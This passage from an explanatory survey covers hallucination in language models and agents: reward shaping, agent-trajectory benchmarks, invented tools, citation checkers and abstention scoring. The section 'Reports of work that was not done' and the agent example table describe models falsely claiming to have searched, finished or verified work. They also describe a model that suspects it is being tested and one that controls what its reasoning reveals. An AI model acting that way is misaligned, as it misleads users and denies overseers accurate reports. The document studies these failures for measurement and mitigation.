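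A plain bonus would encourage the model to add many steps that look deep. GRPO-R instead uses potential-based shaping, which adds the current step's score and subtracts the next step's. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, nearly all of these terms cancel over a whole trace. For example, if three successive scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the sequence ends at zero, the bonuses are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, which sum to the first score, 0.2. In theory, the bonuses therefore redistribute credit between steps without changing which overall behavior earns the most reward.

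The researchers trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,000 mathematics examples. On MATH500, the DeepSeek model scored 77.0% with ordinary GRPO and 78.8% with GRPO-R. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 33.3% to 36.7%, a difference of one question out of 30. The improvement transferred somewhat to graduate-level science. The model's score rose from 35.9% to 41.4% on the hardest subset of GPQA but slipped from 35.9% to 35.7% on the largest version. The Qwen model scored between 24% and 28% on the science tests, where guessing among four options would give 25%.

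Sun and colleagues present GRPO-R as a way to reduce hallucinations, but this comparison measures only accuracy. The score comes from inside the model and does not measure whether a step is true, so a deeply processed false statement can score as high as a true one.

Step-level self-consistency training, or SSC-GRPO, targets facts that a model states correctly in isolation but gets wrong while reasoning. GRPO already produces several traces for each question, and Hu, Hu and colleagues use them to check each step. The model in training compares the step with every other trace in the group and each time labels the step supported (+1), contradicted (−1) or neither (0). Comparisons with traces that reached the right answer have a weight of 0.8, and the others have a weight of 0.2. If four successful traces support a step and three failed ones contradict it, its score is 4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2, or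 2.6.

The training then adjusts each step's share of the advantage. Consistent steps receive more credit in a successful trace and less blame in a failed one. The adjustment is small. With the researchers' settings, a step in a successful trace keeps 90% of its credit even if its score is two standard deviations below the trace's average, and no step can fall below 80%. A false step in a successful trace therefore still becomes more likely, but by less than the steps around it. When the researchers removed the scaling and the limit, training collapsed.

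They trained models on about 8,200 mathematics problems or 2,000 HotpotQA questions. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and includes FSPO, the method that checks reasoning against evidence, for comparison.

| Training | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA | Average, including four math tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 45.9% | 16.4% | 57.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 69.8% | 54.5% | 17.8% | 64.3% |
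| FSPO | 73.4% | 49.1% | 18.7% | 63.1% |
| SSC-GRPO | 71.1% | 55.3% | 19.5% | 66.0% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO, and the step scores added 1.7 points on average. Some of the improvement transferred to HaluEval and TruthfulQA, which were not in the training data. The errors that the method targets fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all cases, while correct answers rose from 66.3% to 72.2%. But these changes are measured against the untrained model, so they do not show how much ordinary GRPO alone would have reduced the errors.

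Here the model being trained also labels its own steps for consistency. GPT-4.1 agreed with 85% of the consistency labels from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and with 76% of its "contradicted" labels. A bigger problem is that a false statement gets a high score if the model repeats it in every trace, including the successful ones. The extra comparisons also made each training step about 43% slower for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

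### Using the direct answer as a reference

Thinking sometimes leads a model to a wrong answer on a question it would have got right by answering directly. Ordinary GRPO can't detect this when every answer in the group comes from thinking mode, because the least bad traces earn a positive advantage even if thinking does badly on the question. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' mixed-mode regularization method, MARGO, puts six answers with thinking and two direct answers in the same group.

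Suppose three of the six thinking answers are right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, leaving aside a tiny bonus for correct formatting. In a group made up only of those six, the average is 0, so right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. Now add two direct answers:

| Direct answers | Group average | Advantage of a right answer with thinking | Advantage of a wrong answer with thinking |
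|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.25 | 0.77 | −1.29 |
| Both wrong | −0.25 | 1.29 | −0.77 |

Successful thinking gets more credit, and failed thinking is penalized less, when the direct answers are wrong than when they are right. The reward itself doesn't favor either thinking or answering directly.

The researchers trained each model on about 5,700 TriviaQA questions on which one mode was much more accurate than the other. Training on a random set of the same size left Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over six sets of factual questions almost unchanged, at 22.9% compared with 22.8% before training. With the selected questions, MARGO raised it to 25.5%, while ordinary GRPO on thinking answers to the same questions raised it only to 23.3%. For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 27.6% before training, 27.9% with ordinary GRPO and 29.6% with MARGO.

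The gains extended to the five sets of questions that were not used in training, and mathematics scores rose slightly. On the three sets where the researchers tracked individual questions, thinking overturned fewer correct answers. The judge, a larger model from the same family called Qwen3-32B, compared each response with a reference answer, so grading did not depend on its own knowledge of the fact. But it also graded the final tests, so any leniency that the models had learned to exploit in training would have raised their test scores too.

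The judge counted abstentions as wrong, so the models did not improve their scores by answering less often. For the same reason, the results do not show whether the models hallucinated less. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 4.1% to 10.0%, but the published scores do not separate the remaining 90% into false answers and admissions of ignorance. Both received a reward of −1, which encourages a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

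## Checking long tasks with tools and many steps

Most of the methods so far check one answer to one question. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. It makes a plan, calls a tool such as a search engine or database, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Researchers call the record of these steps a trajectory.

A model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and the values to give it, known as arguments. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the output to the model's input. Because the model writes the call as text, it can invent a call as easily as it can invent a fact. It can also misread the output, and its later steps may build on the mistake.

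### How an agent can hallucinate

Qiu and colleagues, whose HaluCheck benchmark covers agent trajectories as well as text, distinguish three kinds of agent hallucination. In a planning hallucination, the agent bases its plan on an unsupported premise. In a tool-use hallucination, it makes up a tool or an argument, or passes a value that doesn't fit the task. In a perception hallucination, it makes the right tool call but misreads, omits or distorts the result. An agent can also claim in its final message to have done work it did not do.

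These invented examples come from an agent working on the hospital analyst's trial report:

| Kind | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent assumes that the trial lasted two years and plans to compare relapse rates by year. | The trial report |
| Tool use | It looks up the trial in a registry under a registration number that it made up. | The request and earlier results, none of which contain the number |
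| Perception | The report gives 18 relapses, and the agent notes 12. | The text that the tool returned |
| False report | The registry search fails, and the agent writes that the registry confirms the figures. | The log of tool calls |

The software that runs an agent catches some of these errors, and usually returns an error message when the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist. But a made-up registration number in the right format doesn't trigger an error message, and may even return a different trial. Qiu and colleagues focused on hallucinations like this, which pass the format checks and let the agent continue.

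*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses five categories: planning, retrieval, reasoning, tool use and human interaction. Human interaction covers false information that enters the work through the user's messages.

### How one error spreads

Suppose the analyst's agent has finished its memo and must now arrange follow-up care for 400 patients who will receive the treatment. The agent misread the relapse count, so the memo gives the relapse rate as 10% instead of 15%. The agent passes 400 and 10% to a planning program, which returns 40 expected relapses. The agent then books 40 places at a clinic when it should have booked 60.

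The program worked correctly and the booking matches its output, so a checker that looks only at the last two steps will find nothing wrong.

The agent may also save "relapse rate with treatment: 10%" in its memory, a store of notes that it or other agents can consult in later tasks. The note is more dangerous than the memo because it no longer comes with the trial report. If a later agent checks its work against the note, the check will confirm the error. However, Yu and colleagues point out that a stored false claim spreads only if something reuses it before an independent check corrects it.

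A check could stop this error at several points, but the repair gets larger each time:

| When the check happens | What it compares | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| As the agent reads the report | The noted 12 with the report's table | One number |
| Before it saves the note | The 10% with the report | The count, the rate and the memo |
| Before it books the places | The program's arguments with the report | The same, plus the forecast |
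| After it books them | The booking with the report | The same, plus the booking and any work that used the note |

All four checks refer back to the report. A check that compared each step with just the previous one would catch the misreading only at the first point.

Small risks add up over a long task. If each step has an independent 2% chance of an error, a 20-step task will be free of errors only about 67% of the time.

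### Finding the earliest false step

As with a reasoning trace, repairing a trajectory requires finding where the error began. The checker has to compare each step with everything the agent had at that point: the user's instructions, the tool definitions and all earlier results. It must also distinguish the step that introduces a false value from later steps that only repeat it. In the clinic example, the 10% appears in several steps, and the checker must trace it back to the misread 12.

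For the agent half of HaluCheck, Qiu and colleagues inserted hallucinations into real trajectories. A model must decide whether a trajectory contains a hallucination and, if so, name the earliest step with one. As in the text half, an answer of "uncertain" earns half a point for accuracy. GPT-5.4 had the best accuracy in English, at 72.36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best in Chinese, at 64.55%.

| Model | English: accuracy | English: earliest step found | Chinese: accuracy | Chinese: earliest step found |
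|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.36% | 73.31% | 50.45% | 57.09% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.28% | 76.16% | 64.55% | 54.93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.80% | 71.83% | 50.00% | 50.10% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.93% | 69.64% | 46.05% | 68.07% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.80% | 54.32% | 49.85% | 51.96% |

In Chinese, the 13 models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 45.6% and 54.9%. A model that always gave the same verdict would score 50% on this balanced test, so most of them could barely tell the two kinds of trajectory apart.

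The score for finding the earliest hallucinated step covers only trajectories that contain a hallucination, so false alarms don't lower it. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest score in Chinese, even though its judgments of whether a trajectory contained a hallucination were worse than chance overall. A model like this might help someone who already knows that a trajectory is faulty, but it can't reliably identify the faulty ones.

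The models also rarely expressed uncertainty about the trajectories. GPT-5 Mini did so for more than half of the English text passages but only 0.9% of the English trajectories, and no model did so for more than 2.2% of trajectories in either language. This may be because models are less confident about passages on unfamiliar subjects, whereas a trajectory includes all the evidence needed to judge it. Having that evidence may make a model confident even when it has not followed the evidence correctly.

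#### Which step is responsible

AgentHallu uses errors that agents made on their own. Liu and colleagues ran seven agent systems on questions about general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and tool use. They kept 693 trajectories, with an average of 7.6 steps each. Of these trajectories, 443 led to a wrong final answer that looked plausible. In the first step of one of them, the agent matched three regions labeled X, Y and Z with the wrong places, then passed the mistake to a Python program.

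The benchmark defines the responsible step by what would happen if someone corrected it:

t* = the smallest t for which y ≠ y<sub>true</sub> and y<sup>(t)</sup> = y<sub>true</sub>

Here y is the agent's final answer, y<sub>true</sub> is the correct one, and y<sup>(t)</sup> is the answer the agent would reach if step t were corrected and the later steps were run again. In the clinic example, correcting the count, the rate or the program's arguments would each lead to 60 places. The responsible step is the earliest of these, the misread count.

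The definition works less well when a trajectory contains two independent errors. Correcting only the count would leave the memo's "20%" reduction wrong, because the units would still be confused. The count would therefore not qualify as the step responsible for that figure, even though it came first.

Human annotators traced each error back through the trajectory, aided by suggestions from language models that had seen the correct answer. They agreed on the responsible step in 77.9% of cases before discussing their disagreements.

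The table shows how often models found that step when they received the whole trajectory at once. The last column is an average over five commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Kind of hallucination | Random guess | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Five commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 9.6% | 25.4% | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | 8.8% | 45.1% | 34.6% |
| Reasoning | 10.3% | 64.4% | 54.9% |
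| Human interaction | 7.4% | 50.7% | 47.9% |
| Tool use | 7.2% | 14.6% | 11.6% |
| All | 8.7% | 41.1% | 35.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score. Reasoning errors were the easiest to locate, probably because they are visible in the step's text. A checker can notice a missing tool call or a wrong argument only if it tracks the state of files, accounts or other systems after every action.

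Showing a model one step at a time, and stopping when it reports a hallucination, raised GPT-5's score from 32.7% to 42.7% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 19.0% to 35.9%. However, GPT-5 used more than three times as many tokens this way and became slightly worse at deciding whether a trajectory contained a hallucination at all. Turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's F1 score on that decision from 51.8 to 58.6, but the share of responsible steps it located rose only from 21.2% to 23.5%.

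The task was harder with longer trajectories. GPT-5's score fell from 40.3% on trajectories of up to five steps to 23.9% on those with 11 or more.

These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary trajectories. Liu and colleagues removed every case on which four judge models all agreed, which took out the easy ones, and the models they tested date from 2025. HaluCheck's scores are higher partly because the models tested were newer, and perhaps because its inserted errors are easier to find than natural ones. When Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on HaluCheck, the models got better at HaluCheck and worse at detecting hallucinations in AgentHallu's trajectories.

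### Training in reasoning and invented tools

An agent also needs to recognize when it lacks the tool for a job. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with requests built around 296 tools. Each request needs one particular tool that the model doesn't have, and human reviewers removed requests that a model could answer from general knowledge.

The test has two conditions. In the first, the model has no tools, and the user asks for one by name, for example "get_restaurant_address". In the second, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both, the model should say that the necessary tool is missing. The response counts as a hallucination if the model invents a tool or tries to use the irrelevant one.

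Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool tasks. One version had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and another called tools directly. The data, reward and settings were otherwise the same. They then tried two remedies on the version that reasoned.

| Model | Hallucinations with no tool | Hallucinations with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
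|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, told to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, with preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Reasoning made the training far more effective, but it also made the model far less likely to report that a tool was missing. A general loss of ability does not explain the second effect, because the model followed ordinary instructions almost as well as before and its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

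To test whether the model had simply learned to call a tool at every opportunity, Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model on grade-school mathematics without tools. Hallucination rates in both conditions still rose as training went on. The model's internal activity changed little on mathematics problems but considerably on tool requests, especially in the early and middle layers. This fits the idea that training on one skill disturbed another, although it does not show that the change in activity caused the hallucinations.

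The evidence that reasoning itself is responsible is weaker. The version that reasoned first also learned the tool tasks much better, so some of the gap may come from a stronger tendency to call tools. Switching on thinking mode alone had a smaller effect. With no tool available, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, or from about 12 responses to 16. With an irrelevant tool, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, but Qwen3-32B's rose only from 46.6% to 50.7%.

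Telling the model to use only the tools provided barely helped. Preference training, which trains a model to favor one response in a pair over the other, helped more. The model was trained to say when the tool was missing, but also to use the tool when it was available, so that it would not learn to refuse everything. The training reversed about 60% of the increase in hallucinations, but also about half of the gain on tool tasks.

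Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing these hallucinations unavoidably makes a model less useful, but they tried only two remedies on one model with 7 billion parameters, which isn't enough to establish that. Their results do show that a developer who measures only success on solvable tasks could miss the problem entirely, because the training looked like a clear improvement by that measure.

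### Reports of work that was not done

Results from much larger models suggest that training can greatly reduce a related failure. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge this in its final message. Even if it answers correctly from memory, the user will assume that the answer rests on a search.

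At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed 10 times as often as Astra in OpenAI's original test. OpenAI later updated the test and reported failure rates of 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for Astra.

Another test measures how often models make misleading statements at the end of coding tasks, such as claiming to have finished a change, verified the result or started work in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose these tasks because models tend to report dishonestly on them, and it ran both tests without the instructions it normally gives its models to prevent such behavior. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often users see these failures.

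A simulation based on 54,218 of OpenAI's own coding tasks is closer to ordinary use than the special tests. A monitoring system flagged lower-severity misbehavior, which includes overstating success, in 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses and 13.62% of Astra's. This improvement is much smaller than the one in the special tests. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its behavior in the simulation may be a less reliable guide to its behavior in real work.

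OpenAI's results are only partly comparable with those of *The Reasoning Trap*, because OpenAI compared two finished models that differ in many ways and did not isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, the results show that a highly capable reasoning model can learn to admit that a tool is unavailable, which counts against the claim that the loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

OpenAI classes these false reports as deception. Yu and colleagues reserve that word for cases with evidence of deliberate concealment, since a model can make the same false statement without intending to hide anything. A checker doesn't have to determine intent. If an agent writes that all the tests passed, a program can look in the log for the command that ran them and read the result.

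The log is also better evidence than the reasoning trace. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to mention its own misbehavior in its reasoning, and is better able to control what it writes there.

### Long conversations and web search

Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next in a conversation. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 opening questions for *HalluHard*, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on coding. Another language model reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers.

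Outside coding, the model must cite a source for every factual claim. A checking system extracts the claims from each answer, searches for each cited source and reads its text, even if it is a PDF. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, is wrongly described or doesn't support the claim. One model cited a real paper on the SimpleQA test to support the claim that the test's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper says the answers should not change over time.

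In coding, the checker looks for nonexistent packages and invented functions or arguments. If it finds even one, the whole response counts as a hallucination. The table gives hallucination rates with and without web search. The coding figures are shares of responses, and the others are shares of claims.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
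| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Search greatly improved results on research and medical questions, but it slightly raised the hallucination rate of GPT-5.2 in law and of Opus 4.5 in coding. Both increases are small and could be due to chance, since each score is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses.

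With search, the models usually cited real papers but still often attributed claims to them that the papers did not support. On research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's rate of wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. The rate of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so they may have filled in the details from a title, an abstract or memory. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia-style pages, and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Opus 4.5's easier sources may explain much of its lower rate, though for some purposes a specialist would prefer the papers.

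Search works much better when one short fact answers the question. GPT-5 with thinking and search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA. HalluHard's questions require long answers that combine details from several documents, and each detail needs support.

The scores also depend on the checking system. On a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of judgments about whether the source supported the claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. A claim that fails the check may still be true if the model cited the wrong source.

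In the three subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later answers. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation, probably because the model sees its earlier answers each time it writes a new one. In coding, rates tended to fall. The conversations usually began with a broad request and narrowed to one function or error message, which gave the model fewer chances to make things up.

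Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions about obscure or made-up facts and works. The models were more likely to abstain when an artwork or paper was invented than when it was real but little known. The models may have learned just enough about an obscure paper to guess at an answer. An agent that correctly abstains when asked about an invented paper may therefore still misstate the findings of a real one. Finding the real paper in a search does not help unless the agent also reads it.

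## Deciding what to do with a warning

After a warning, a system can release the claim, search for more evidence, revise the claim, abstain or ask a person. Yu and colleagues note that a detector's score alone isn't enough to choose the right action.

The right response to a warning depends partly on the kind of error. In the hospital memo, the misread relapse count calls for a revision, and the invented review calls for a search. If the search finds nothing, the system can delete the reference or ask the analyst where it came from. The response also depends on how likely the warning is to be right, and on how much harm would come from acting on a false warning or ignoring a correct one.

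### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose a checker with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate is run on 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. It flags 45 of the 50 false claims, but also 95 of the 950 true ones. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct.

The check still reduces the share of false claims from 5% to 0.6%, or five of the 860 claims that pass. But deleting all 140 flagged claims would remove about two true claims for each false one.

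A short formula shows what drives this:

odds that a flag is right = odds that a claim is false × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

In the example, the ratio of correct to incorrect flags is 50/950 × 0.9/0.1, or 45 to 95. When false claims are rare, the false-positive rate matters most. Cutting it from 10% to 1% would increase the share of flags that are correct from 32% to 83%, while raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase that share only to 34%.

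The best action also depends on costs. Suppose that releasing a false claim costs $100, deleting a sound one costs $20, and having a person check a claim costs $5. For a flagged claim, the expected cost is about $32 for release, $14 for deletion and $5 for a check by a person, so the system should ask a person. If the check cost $15, deletion would be slightly cheaper. For a claim that passed, release costs about 60 cents on average, less than a check by a person. Automatic revision is risky because two-thirds of the flagged claims are sound, and a revision could spoil them.

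### Invented citations as a test case

Academic conferences face this problem on a large scale. GPTZero, a company that makes detection software, audited the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found fabricated citations in 53 of them. ICLR, another such conference, ran an automatic reference checker on its 2026 submissions. The conference rejected papers with confirmed fabrications but reported that the checker had a significant false-positive rate.

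*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs and language models that check whether references are correct. Its benchmark has 2,526 references, some correct and others false in one of 14 ways, such as an identifier that leads nowhere or a real paper listed under the wrong authors. The benchmark doesn't test whether a cited work supports the claim it is cited for.

More than half of the references in the main test are false, but Kim and colleagues estimate a rate of about 2% for real submissions. So the table applies each checker's measured rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them false. The language models worked from memory, and the DOI lookup only tests whether a reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, leads anywhere.

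| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | False references caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 10 | 49 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 18 | 151 | 10.7% |
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 4 | 42 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 17 | 403 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 18 | 688 | 2.6% |

Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 catch the same number of false references, but DeepSeek raises more than four times as many false alarms. Kim and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek costs $0.25 to run per 1,000 references, compared with $5.00 for Opus, but that saving disappears once someone has to check the flags. At two minutes per flag, checking would take almost 24 hours for DeepSeek and under six for Opus. Four smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did even worse. Their recall was excellent, but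 only because they flagged more than 95% of all the references, which made them almost useless as checkers.

The subtle errors were the hardest to catch. The median model found 52% of the references with swapped authors and 67% of those whose titles were off by a word or two.

#### When searching makes the warnings worse

The first attempts to have models look up references mostly added false alarms. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could use a reference-checking program, its recall reached 99.0%, but its false-positive rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1%. GPT-5.1 with access to several databases caught 96.7% of the false references and wrongly flagged 47.8% of the correct ones.

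Kim and colleagues attribute this to how the models used the results. They tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, but no single database covers everything. To test the explanation, the researchers took the models out of the process and applied three fixed rules to the same search results from three databases:

| Flag the reference if | Recall | False-positive rate |
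|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Most databases lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The strictest rule cut false alarms by a factor of 15 but missed most of the errors, because a real title with the wrong venue or authors still produces a match. A better rule checks whether the paper is missing from all the databases and also looks for contradictions, such as a record of the same paper with different authors. If only one database lacks the paper, the right label is "undecided", and the next step is another search or a review by a person. The same applies when a lookup fails for technical reasons. In the tests, one database rejected the researchers' access key, and a careless checker could treat that as "no record found".

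#### False-positive rates don't travel well

A false-positive rate measured on one set of references may not hold for another. GPT-5.1 with the reference-checking program had a rate of 47.0% on machine-learning papers but only 4.5% on a set of citations written by ChatGPT on 42 varied topics. The correct references in that set were all journal articles that databases record well. GPT-5.1 without search wrongly flagged 75.9% of papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41.1% of older ones. Many of the newer papers were too recent for its training data, and it apparently treated unfamiliar papers as invented.

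Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but had little effect on which models did best. Opus 4.7's rate was 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, under the same model name and with the same prompt. Anyone who relies on such a checker should therefore measure its rate on their own material, and do so again from time to time.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a hallucination. Some people would call a real paper with the wrong venue a careless citation rather than an invented one, and conferences haven't agreed on which it is. Since a flag is an accusation against a named author, Kim and colleagues recommend treating it as a reason for a person to check the citation, not as a finding.

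### Why models guess

A model that abstained whenever it was unsure would need fewer warnings. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) that the usual scoring of models discourages abstaining. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and nothing from "I don't know". Guessing never scores lower than abstaining, so developers who train and select models for high scores end up with models that guess.

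Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions and to penalize wrong answers accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model whose answer has probability *c* of being right, the expected score from answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under accuracy-only scoring, the 60% guess would score 0.6 points on average.

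The threshold can vary with the task. It might be 0.5 for a quiz, so that a wrong answer cancels out a right one, and 0.99 for a question about a drug dose, so that a wrong answer loses 99 points.

Partial credit for uncertainty doesn't always give a model a reason to express doubt. In HaluCheck, Qiu and colleagues gave half a point for an answer of "uncertain", an idea inspired by Kalai's work. With only two possible verdicts, the likelier one is right at least half the time, so a model that always picks it can expect at least half a point and never gains by expressing doubt. The half point reduces how much a model's expected score drops when it answers "uncertain", but a stronger incentive would need a penalty for wrong verdicts.

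The remedy also assumes that a model is more confident when it is right. In the citation tests, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 typically reported 95% confidence whether they were right or wrong. Such a model would answer at any threshold below 95%, however often it was wrong. Confidence was more useful in the Claude models. Setting aside the 10% of references on which Opus 4.7 was least confident reduced its false-positive rate from 15.4% to 9.8%.

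### Whether reasoning models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models would abstain from answering questions drawn from 20 datasets. Some of the questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary detail. Training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training covers most. A carefully written instruction made the models abstain more often, but did not fix their difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

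That result fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, since training in reasoning usually rewards right answers but not abstaining. But it describes models from 2025 and earlier, and later reasoning models differ widely. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than the earlier o4-mini. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answers more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, and its hallucination rate on one knowledge test rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

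### How to read a hallucination rate

The test behind that 50% figure is AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and drops those that had become too easy. Models answer from memory, and the test reports three figures:

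- Accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + questions not attempted)
- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate excludes questions the model got right, so it is not the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

A model can therefore lead on accuracy and still have a high hallucination rate. In the late-2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong, which leaves about 9% partial or not attempted, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest rate, 4%.

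The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose that, in every hundred questions, Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one it now declines. It would make no more false statements, but its rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the company's overall index and the hallucination result a weight of 5%. On these rounded figures, the new knowledge would add 0.10 points to the index through accuracy and subtract 0.14 through the hallucination rate.

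In September 2026, on the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had slightly higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% compared with 65.4%) but a much higher hallucination rate (72.6% compared with 63.6%). Per 1,000 questions, the newer model gave 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, so it did not change. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty would have been three points per wrong answer. The 18 extra errors would then have subtracted 54 points, and the newer model would have scored lower.

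### Looking reliable by answering little

A very low hallucination rate may only mean that a model rarely answers. The third-lowest rate in the late-2026 results, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate was 1%, from the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B. Models of this size can't store much specialized knowledge, so they probably achieve these rates by declining most questions, which is honest but not very useful.

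The table shows a clear case from the trivia experiments by Altinisik and colleagues. It compares the small model Qwen2.5-3B with three versions of it that abstain when unsure. The last three columns give threshold scores calculated from the published results, in points per 100 questions.

| Version | Correct | Coverage | Selective risk | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
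| Original | 55.5% | 96.0% | 42.2% | 15.0 | −66.0 | −309.0 |
| Knowledge probing | 33.5% | 39.2% | 14.5% | 27.8 | 16.4 | −17.8 |
| Self-consistency | 14.8% | 16.5% | 10.4% | 13.1 | 9.7 | −0.5 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 50.0% | 63.7% | 21.5% | 36.3 | 8.9 | −73.3 |

Self-consistency has the lowest selective risk, but it achieves this by declining five out of six questions. The questions it declined that the original model had answered correctly make up 40.6% of the total. The original model has the highest accuracy, but two-fifths of its answers are wrong. VeriFY scores best at a threshold of 0.5 and knowledge probing at 0.75. At 0.9, every version scores below zero, so never answering would score higher. The models were not given the threshold and might have behaved differently if they had been.

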